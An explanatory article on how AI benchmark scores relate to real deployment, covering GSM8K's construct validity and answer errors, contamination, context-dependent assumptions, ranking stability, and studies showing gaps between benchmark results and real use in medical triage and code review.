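# How Evaluation Developers Account for the Limits of AI Benchmarks and Their Dependence on Deployment Context

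## What is a benchmark score supposed to show?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI models. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it is usually a list of questions with accepted answers, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. The word comes from land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a horizontal groove used as a reference point for measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, which is any systematic test of an AI model or system. Other kinds include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and studies with users.

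Benchmarks are cheaper and faster to run than most other evaluations, and many people rely on them. Engineers run them during development to see whether a change has helped. Companies publish the scores when they announce a new model. The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. In each case, people want to learn more from the score than how well the model answered the benchmark's questions.

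### From a construct to a number

GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is simple enough to examine closely, and several later groups have done so. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) explain in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that they made it because the largest language models of the day did well at many things but still struggled with calculations of several steps. They hired contractors to write problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, all within reach of a bright middle school student, and set 1,000 of them aside as the test. In one sample problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three of them drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. The task is to work out how many sodas are left.

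*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to illustrate the steps that connect a benchmark to a conclusion. The builders start with a construct (the paper calls it a phenomenon), which is the abstract quality they want to measure. For GSM8K, this is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the builders choose a task that should require it, in this case answering school word problems. They also choose a metric, a rule that turns responses into a number. GSM8K's metric is exact match, which checks whether the model's final answer equals the stored answer. The last step is a claim about the construct, for instance that one model reasons better than another.

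Even exact match, seemingly the least troublesome link, involves choices that can affect a score. The software that Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* scores only the last number in a response. A model can therefore earn the point with bad reasoning, a possibility that Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged when they labelled solutions by their final answers alone. It can also lose the point by giving the right answer in an unexpected format, though Zhang and colleagues re-read some models' answers by hand and found that this made little difference to their results. Two published GSM8K scores may also differ because only one model had a calculator, even if both models reason equally well. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator because the models often made arithmetic mistakes, while *Holistic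 Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, did not provide one.

### How the claim widens

By 2024, the best models scored roughly 95% on GSM8K. The narrowest claim such a score supports is that a model solves 95% of these problems, and even that depends on the answer key being correct. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors solve every problem a second time, then fixed or removed those where the answers disagreed. When they checked a smaller sample again, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. They estimated that this share of problems had serious errors or ambiguities, and added that a larger share might contain subtle errors.

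The caution was justified, because the paper's own answer to the soda problem is 11 and the correct answer is 14. The guests drink nine, eight and five of the 36 sodas, but the printed solution subtracts three more that nobody in the problem drinks. Exact-match grading would mark 14 wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of GSM8K problems with errors at 5%. One of its examples has ten cattle stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second. When a model scores 95%, the share of problems with errors is therefore about as large as the share marked wrong.

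Solving the problems twice checked reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Chance is one limit on reliability. If a model gets 95% of such problems right in the long run, then nineteen times out of twenty it will score between about 93.6% and 96.4% on a new random sample of 1,000. A half-point lead over another model is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model is better. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested statistical methods for stating such margins more precisely, using results from 22 models.

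The other threat to reliability is disagreement between raters, which grows when the right answer is a matter of judgement. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks, one of whom needed experts to label harm in conversations about mental health. He said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, and that he had to organise training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Raters can also agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Another of the developers called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity".

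A slightly wider claim is that the model solves school problems of this kind, including ones that are not in the test. A score supports this claim only if the model was not trained on the test questions. GSM8K is public and companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model may repeat an answer from its training data without working it out. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by commissioning 1,205 new problems that closely matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. The leading models' scores hardly dropped, and Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Prior exposure seems to have inflated some scores without making them meaningless.

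Concluding that "the model reasons well" is a longer step, because the claim is now about the construct rather than a kind of question. It requires construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is said to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the question plainly: "Are we measuring what we claim to measure?" GSM8K is an imperfect measure of mathematical reasoning. None of its word problems goes beyond early algebra or calls for a proof, and they also demand careful reading, so a model can fail by misunderstanding a sentence. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths, but they are less comfortable when people stretch the result to "logical reasoning". NIST describes the same mismatch as common and also uses mathematical reasoning as its example.

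In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make the point with harder problems. A model's high score on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The score is much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which in their account also includes common sense and adaptability. Since the same score can support one claim but not another, it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid or invalid outright. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

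If scores on a test reliably predict something else that people can measure, such as marks in a university algebra course, a user may rely on the prediction without first defining a construct such as reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues take this argument from the testing specialists Lissitz and Samuelsen. It suits anyone with a practical decision to make, but it requires data showing that the prediction holds.

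Buyers usually care about the widest claim, that the model will help in a particular job. Suppose a school wants a homework assistant and picks the model with the highest GSM8K score. The school is assuming that its pupils' questions resemble those in the test (a task assumption) and that correct answers will lead to learning (an outcome assumption). The first may not hold because most GSM8K questions are complete and tidy, while pupils may type half a question and leave out a number. The second may not hold because the score is based on correct final figures, and pupils need an explanation they can follow. Both assumptions concern external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test.

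Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for journalists and policymakers, reports that many AI models for skin images score highly on a standard collection of pictures. When researchers tested popular models on a benchmark that separates results by skin tone, performance fell significantly on darker skin. A clinic whose patients are mostly dark-skinned would have been wrong to rely on the models' scores on the standard collection. The usual remedy is to make the test more like the intended use. For a model in a customer-facing application, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends prompts, a style of interaction and a level of difficulty close to those of real usage.

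### Assumptions and limitations

An assumption is something that must be true for a score to support the conclusion someone draws from it. One example is that the model has not seen the test questions, which may be true of some models but not others. A limitation is a known constraint on what a result can show. For example, GSM8K contains only elementary arithmetic, a limitation that applies to every model and every reader.

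A benchmark's developers can state its limitations when they publish it. They can also list its assumptions, but they often cannot check them. In 2021, nobody at OpenAI could have known what text a company would use to train a model three years later, or what pupils at a particular school would type. If someone later tests an assumption and it fails, it becomes a limitation. Readers could only suspect that GSM8K scores were too high for some model families until Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems and confirmed it, so the 2021 paper could not have reported this limitation.

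### Who builds, reports and uses a score

Evaluation developers design and build the tests. Li and colleagues interviewed five of them, recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media. The interviewees hoped their benchmarks would measure progress in the field and allow comparison between companies, and one wanted a way to hold model developers accountable that those developers did not control. Five people recruited this way cannot represent the whole profession, but the first two aims are also the traditional ones in computer science.

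The model developer trains the model and often reports its score. It wants to know whether its methods are improving, and it wants its product to compare well. One interviewee thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. A model developer can also build the benchmark itself, as OpenAI did with GSM8K, which it first used on its own GPT-3 models. A third-party evaluator may also run the test, as Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did.

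A deployer uses the model in a product or service, and needs to know which model to choose and whether any of them is good enough. Other readers have to make decisions based on the score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the technical staff who build models into other systems. Regulators also belong in this group, and they mostly want accountability.

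The same score can be useful to some of these people and not to others. Vendrow and colleagues report that researchers typically drop a benchmark once models reach about 90 to 95%, because they can no longer use it to tell strong models apart and they attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions. By early 2025 some companies had stopped reporting GSM8K scores for this reason. This is sensible for measuring progress, but a deployer who needs sums to be right every time would want to know what is in the last 5%. When Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions from fifteen such benchmarks, they found that models still got some of the valid questions wrong.

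Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, offers readers three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match? Readers can often answer the first from an announcement. For the second, they depend on the evaluation developer, who knows how the questions came about and what compromises went into them. The third also requires knowledge of the setting in which people will use the model, and the evaluation developer may know no more about that than anyone else. "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used", one developer told Li and colleagues, although the team had put it online and presented it at a conference. Because different people hold the knowledge needed for a sound decision, much depends on what they tell each other, including what evaluation developers share about the limits of their tests.

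## Why does a result depend on the setting the benchmark was built for?

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares asking whether a model is good to asking whether a glass is good. A parent buying for a toddler wants a glass that will not break, while someone pouring wine for the boss wants one that will impress. Benchmark developers make similar choices about the user and the purpose, often without writing them down.

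Suppose a group of tax advisers writes 1,000 questions about income tax, each with an agreed answer, to find out which models could help in their own offices. A tax authority later needs an assistant for its public helpline, finds the benchmark online and picks the highest-scoring model. Such borrowing is common. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

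### From advisers' questions to callers' questions

The advisers write questions in the language of their profession. One might ask whether a sole trader may deduct a proportion of household costs for a room in mixed use, while a caller would type "can i claim for my spare room". The model has to recognise that these are the same question before it can apply its knowledge of tax, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it can. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in medicine. Seven physicians with an average of 24 years' experience wrote and reviewed the cases in one benchmark, whereas patients would have to describe their own symptoms.

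The advisers also put every relevant fact into the question, because otherwise they could not agree on an answer. A caller with a spare room may not mention that she also has a salaried job, because she doesn't know it matters. A good assistant would ask her, but on the benchmark a model that replies with a question gets no mark, so the ranking may favour models that guess.

Once the assistant asks the caller a question, the exchange becomes a conversation. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks for generative AI consist of separate questions and answers. In a conversation, the caller may contradict herself or change the subject. She may also spot a mistake and give the model a second chance, but a wrong guess in the first reply can affect all the later ones. A score on single questions can't show which of these two effects is larger.

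For the helpline, the authority also writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a search of official guidance, adds a filter that blocks some replies and sets a rule for passing callers to staff. The advisers tested the model without any of these. Search may raise its accuracy well above the benchmark score, or it may fetch guidance for the wrong year. Hutchinson and colleagues call an evaluation "application-centric" if it covers the software and people around a model and is meant to predict what will happen in that setting. Most published tests are instead "learner-centric", meaning they compare learning methods, and can leave the setting out.

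The benchmark treats the model's answer as final, but on the helpline the caller decides what to put on the form, and she may misread the reply, distrust it or follow someone else's advice. If the authority instead has staff approve each reply, the best model may not be the one with the fewest errors. Staff will catch a plainly absurd reply, but they may well approve one that is wrong and reads smoothly.

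The authority wants correct tax returns, but the benchmark counts correct answers and treats every wrong answer equally. Telling a caller that she owes nothing when she does could lead to a penalty, while sending her to a member of staff unnecessarily wastes ten minutes. Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language and found that most of the popular metrics were likewise fairly insensitive to the type of error.

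Deciding what counts as correct also takes judgement, even in tax law. Advisers work for their clients, so they may give full marks to the reply that finds the largest lawful saving. The tax authority may want its assistant only to explain the rules. A reply that describes a legal loophole would then score well on the advisers' benchmark but be unwelcome on the authority's helpline. A safety benchmark might class the same reply as harmful or harmless, depending on who wrote the guidelines.

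Finally, tax rates and allowances change, so the answer key goes out of date and a model that gives the current figure is marked wrong. Callers' questions also change, for instance when a new tax is introduced. Old test data is not unusual. The papers that Hutchinson and colleagues read dated from 2017 to 2021, and two of them tested models on a 2003 dataset for finding names in English text.

### What a better benchmark can fix

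Raman and colleagues sort assumptions by the data needed to check them. Let P_B be the distribution of prompt–response pairs in the benchmark, meaning how often each pair occurs, and let P_D be the same distribution in deployment. A task assumption is one that a researcher can test as the hypothesis P_B = P_D. The tax authority could collect a few hundred real conversations and compare their vocabulary, missing facts and number of turns with the benchmark's. Assumptions about much of the surrounding software are also task assumptions, because a search tool or a filter changes the responses in these pairs.

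An outcome assumption is that the benchmark's scoring rule tracks what the deployer wants. Testing it requires data from outside the pairs, such as what the caller did next. Under outcome assumptions, Raman and colleagues ask who makes the final decision and whether the measured result is a good proxy for the one that matters. Schwartz and colleagues similarly distinguish first-order effects, such as the accuracy of a reply, from second-order effects, which follow once people use the system. They think benchmarks largely cannot measure second-order effects.

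Two towns could have identical helplines, where callers type the same things and get the same replies, so P_D is the same. In one town people do what the assistant suggests and their tax returns improve, while in the other they ignore it and nothing changes. Nobody could tell the towns apart from the conversations, however many they collected.

A little arithmetic shows what this means for benchmark design. Suppose the authority measures everything as a percentage of cases that go right. The evaluation–deployment gap, meaning performance in use minus performance on the benchmark, is then the sum of two parts:

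*result in use − benchmark score = (score on real conversations − benchmark score) + (result in use − score on real conversations)*

The "score on real conversations" is what the model would get if someone applied the benchmark's scoring rule to actual calls. A benchmark developer can shrink the first part by using callers' own questions, leaving out facts and allowing several turns. The first part disappears if P_B equals P_D. The second part depends on the scoring rule and on what callers do, so changing the benchmark's questions doesn't affect it. The two parts were about equal in the one medical study that Raman and colleagues analysed this way.

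A developer might try to address the second part by changing the scoring rule, say by giving extra marks to replies that callers are likely to follow. But someone would first have to study callers to find out which replies those are. Drug researchers sometimes measure a surrogate, a quicker or cheaper sign of the outcome, where earlier research has linked the two. Benchmark developers could do the same if such a link had been established. Without one, Raman and colleagues recommend behavioural studies or randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the assistant. They also mention changing the service until the assumption becomes true, for example by sending reminders so that users act on the model's recommendation. The tax authority, for instance, might let the assistant fill in the form.

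The problem is smaller in some fields. Raman and colleagues accept that coding tests can represent deployment well, because a developer can run the code in a closed environment. A patient's or a caregiver's behaviour is much harder to reproduce.

Their division is not exact, and they say themselves that assumptions lie along a spectrum. An outdated answer key, for example, is hard to classify. If the law changes while callers keep asking the same questions and the model keeps giving the same replies, P_B still equals P_D, but some of the marks are now wrong. Comparing conversations would not reveal the error, but an adviser who knows the current rules could find it without a trial. The norms behind the key are a similar case, because a developer can rewrite the key to suit the authority once the authority has said what it wants.

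The test P_B = P_D is also stricter than a deployer needs, because callers may spell worse than advisers without making the model less accurate. A comparison that finds no difference proves little if the sample is small or the wrong features are compared, which is why Raman and colleagues still want someone who knows the field to choose what to compare.

### Can a model be safe, or generally able, in the abstract?

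If the setting matters this much, some claims about a model on its own may have no clear meaning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue this about safety in *AI safety is not a model property*. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. An email that urges a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary unless the attachment is malicious, and the model writing the email has no access to the attachment. It could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write such emails for anyone. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email scanners.

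Benchmarks of refusals are limited for the same reason. Someone who asks the tax helpline which expenses inspectors seldom check might be a cheat or a nervous shopkeeper, so developers can't write an answer key that marks a refusal as right or wrong without knowing who is asking.

The essay's argument is narrower than its title. It deals mainly with misuse, and it accepts that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used. It also sets aside people's reliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and presumably tax advice, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes sense to study in models. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that a blanket rule is unhelpful because some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment. Given the essay's concessions, the two positions are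 similar. A safety benchmark can show how a model responds to certain prompts, but when requests look innocent, judging whether those responses prevent harm requires knowledge of the deployment.

The argument about general ability is older. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares "general" benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is just for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper's two main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on them as progress towards general vision or language understanding.

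There was no systematic basis for treating either GLUE or ImageNet as a general benchmark. GLUE's builders asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down partly on practical grounds such as licensing. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. If its builders had searched the web in Hindi instead of English, the pictures for "wedding" and even "spice" would have looked quite different. Raji and colleagues doubt that adding more data would help, because even a much larger dataset would not cover everything in the world.

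They also object to averaging accuracy over unrelated tasks. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might need 99% or more.

Early benchmarks had narrower aims. In the 1960s, buyers used standard jobs to compare computers from different vendors. In the 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted the Common Task Framework, under which rival teams worked on the same data and a referee scored them. The tasks were practical, such as speech recognition and machine translation, so people could ask whether the test resembled the work the system would do. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to return to concrete tasks in a stated context, and want researchers to study broader abilities with other methods.

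### The case for a fixed test

Fitting each test to its setting makes results hard to compare. If the tax authority writes one test and a bank writes another, nobody can use the two results to tell which organisation has the better model. A fixed test puts the same questions to every model under the same conditions, and if it is unrealistic, it is equally unrealistic for all of them. Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, defends benchmarks in a similar way in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He lists the usual complaints and grants that "all of this is true", but argues that the useful product of a benchmark is the ranking, not the score.

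Results from image classification support him. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following ImageNet's original procedure. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) report that models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new data, but their ranking held. On one version of the new test, the thirteen leading models lost a point or less and none moved by more than one place. Other researchers later made ImageNot, a set of noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

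Model rankings can also carry over to other data in narrow text tasks. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of library-style records, includes a test of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. In an early comparison, the ranking of these models by how well they classified SHELF's texts by subject had rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 with their rankings on two collections of natural text, where 1 would mean an identical order.

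Rankings of large language models have been less consistent across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 76% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, reached only 0.55 despite their shared subject.

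The three researchers suspected that the rankings disagreed because companies train their models on different data, so some models have trained on more material like the test. They gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average tau rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs, and tau for the two maths benchmarks rose to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together, using a method that needs no separate training examples. Differences in training therefore seem to explain much of the disagreement between rankings, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models.

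This is good news for a company that plans to train a model further on its own examples. If the tax authority means to use a model without further training, the lower figure is the relevant one, and the winner on the advisers' benchmark is only a sensible first candidate. Overall rankings that combine many tasks can also be fragile. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular benchmark of this kind can change the order of the strongest ones.

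A model can also rank higher for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) gives an example from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. The system LingMess beat LinkAppend by 65.5 to 64.3 on the LitBank dataset, but the order was not the same on every dataset. LingMess may have led on LitBank because it picks out fewer mentions of people and things wherever it is used, and LitBank labels only certain types of mention. The paper argues that a ranking is a measurement and needs the same evidence of validity as a score. Two models on the tax benchmark could swap places for a similar reason if one tends to guess and the other to ask.

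Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be enough for the authority to decide whether to use the top model, because the best of six candidates may still be too unreliable for the public. Freiesleben and Zezulka think ImageNet rankings are a sound guide to research progress, but they set extra conditions for deciding to use a model. The rule for acting on the model's score has to reflect the value of the results, treat different groups fairly and cause no wider harm. Studies of ranking transfer like these compare one test with another, so they can show that a different set of questions would probably put the same model first, but not that people who called it would file better tax returns than people who called the runner-up.

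## How much does performance change between benchmark and use?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) both tested models and studied what people did with the models' help. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they were ill. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very bad headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

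Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the first group's answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants received credit for naming any condition on the combined list. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. The control group, which had no model, could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers, with at most two from each person.

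### What changed when people joined in

When researchers gave the models the full scenario and asked them directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%, where guessing would give 20%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Performance therefore fell by more than 60 points on naming conditions but by just over 12 on choosing care, in the same trial with the same participants, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on what the researcher measures.

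The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly that people with a model had, which implies that it succeeded in a little under half of cases. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in choosing the level of care. A health service considering a chatbot should care more about this comparison than about the 61-point gap. If the control group had named conditions correctly in only 10% of cases, the gap would have been just as wide, but the chatbot would have been a great help.

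The researchers also searched the conversations to see how often the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Names a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chooses the right level of care, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

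Command R+ ranked last of the three models on the first row and first on the second. The margins of error on the second row are about six points either way, so the change in order may be due to chance, but these results alone are no reason to expect the order to stay the same.

Some of the loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out symptoms that the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people given the brain bleed scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

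Performance fell further when people chose among the model's suggestions. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. This was only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients reliably predicted how people fared with the models. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark for humans, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant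 condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and they struggled with different scenarios. On the level of care, the simulated and human results were weakly related. Adding several turns to a benchmark is evidently not enough if the simulated users don't behave like real ones.

The trial also differs from real use. Its participants were healthy and were paid £2.25 each, whereas someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully or might panic. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better.

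### Splitting the 61 points

Raman and colleagues used this trial to estimate how much each broken assumption costs. They write the evaluation–deployment gap as a sum:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

R_B is the model's performance on the benchmark, R_D is its performance in deployment, and Γ_a is the contribution of assumption *a*. Starting from the benchmark and dropping one assumption at a time gives the contributions.

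The models were right in 95% of cases when given a complete description written by doctors. Their accuracy fell to 83% when a single message in the patient's words replaced that description, a 12-point drop due to the wording and content of the query. Allowing several turns lowered it another 19 points, to 64%. Both drops, 31 points in total, come from task assumptions, which conversation data can check. The participants' own answers were right in 34% of cases, and Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30-point drop to outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the replies.

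How the gap divides depends on the 64% figure, which Raman and colleagues describe only as the result of comparing single-turn with multi-turn user queries. The nearest figures in the trial, in the second row of the table, average 68.6%. The 64% lies within the margin of error for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but below it for Command R+. With 68.6% in its place, the task assumptions would account for about 26 points and the rest for about 35, so "roughly half each" would still just about hold. It is also a little surprising that extra turns would lower the result by 19 points, since they give people a chance to add symptoms, so this step may reflect more than the number of turns.

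The order of the steps also affects how much of the drop is attributed to each one. Suppose the models would still score 93% in a conversation of several turns if a doctor wrote the messages, because the first message would already contain everything. Someone who changed the number of turns first would then attribute 2 points to the turns (95 to 93) and 29 to the patients' wording (93 to 64). The total is still 31, but the wording now looks like the larger problem instead of the smaller one. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the contributions as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. They trust a contribution more if it is large along several paths.

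The last 30 points have a different weakness. They are what was left over after the other two steps, so they include the effects of anything nobody modelled. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), the same team's later summary for general readers, attributes all 30 to "decision mediation", meaning that the patient makes the final decision, and explains it as a matter of whether patients follow what the model tells them. The trial's counts suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Two thirds of the conditions that the models mentioned were wrong, so a participant could follow the model faithfully and still lose the point. The scoring also changes at this step, because a conversation gets the point if any of its suggestions (2.21 on average) is relevant, while participants had only 1.33 attempts on average.

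A benchmark could measure part of this without human participants, for instance by checking whether the model clearly identifies one condition as the most likely. Better benchmarks may therefore be able to close more than half of the gap. Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers from this one trial may not apply to others.

### Health workers who liked the help

Raman and colleagues also describe a study by Hager and colleagues (2024), which compared models' results on licensing exams with their diagnoses for real patients' cases from the MIMIC-IV dataset. Performance was up to 15% lower on the real cases. Unlike in the trial, no patients used the models themselves, so the drop came from the cases and how the models received information about them.

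The other study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2026), did not use an exam. It looked at health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. With a language model's help, the workers reconsidered which tests to order and what diagnosis to make, and they rated the notes written with its help more highly. These responses suggested that the model was useful, but Raman and colleagues report that it did not make the workers any better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The workers' good opinion was a poor proxy for good decisions, and showing this required comparing the tests they gave with the patients' actual need for them.

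### From passing tests to merged code

Coding ought to be an easier case for benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and an automated grader passes it if the right tests succeed. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the project.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, an indication of how much such judgements vary. METR therefore rescaled the acceptance rates so that 68% counted as 100%, and a model whose changes were accepted 34% of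 the time would score 50%. The rescaled rates were on average 24 points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, which the grader does not check. This also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems in the sample and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

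METR leaves open that the models could have done better. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions would probably have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24 points are best read as a measurement of that generation. Models have improved a great deal since, and METR's staff now find them harder to test (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

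Coding scores can also be too low. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects are sometimes overly strict because they were written to check one particular solution. METR checked its sample for this by showing maintainers some changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one of 27 problems.

Even merged code may need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by five AI coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the people's. About 70% of the fixes to the agents' changes came from the same agent that made the change, so the extra human labour may be smaller than the ratio suggests.

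An employer may care most about how long work takes. In a METR experiment from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer over their tasks, even though the best models of the period could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. METR began a second experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so the researchers could not measure their time properly. The slowdown in the first experiment was real for the tools and developers studied, but it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

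A more recent comparison comes from June 2026, when a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks. People who had been using it in the coding tool Claude Code went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, and Yining Hua of Harvard studied what happened to their work. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about her paper, the rate at which they merged changes barely moved, and five upgrades to better models during 2026 brought no reliable rise either. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because for two weeks developers can make up for a worse model by working harder or putting off difficult jobs, and a count of merged changes would show neither.

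### Leading an index and doing the job

Outside medicine and coding, the research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on its own office work. It combines many benchmarks into a single index of models' capabilities. In October 2026, it gave six models eleven tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

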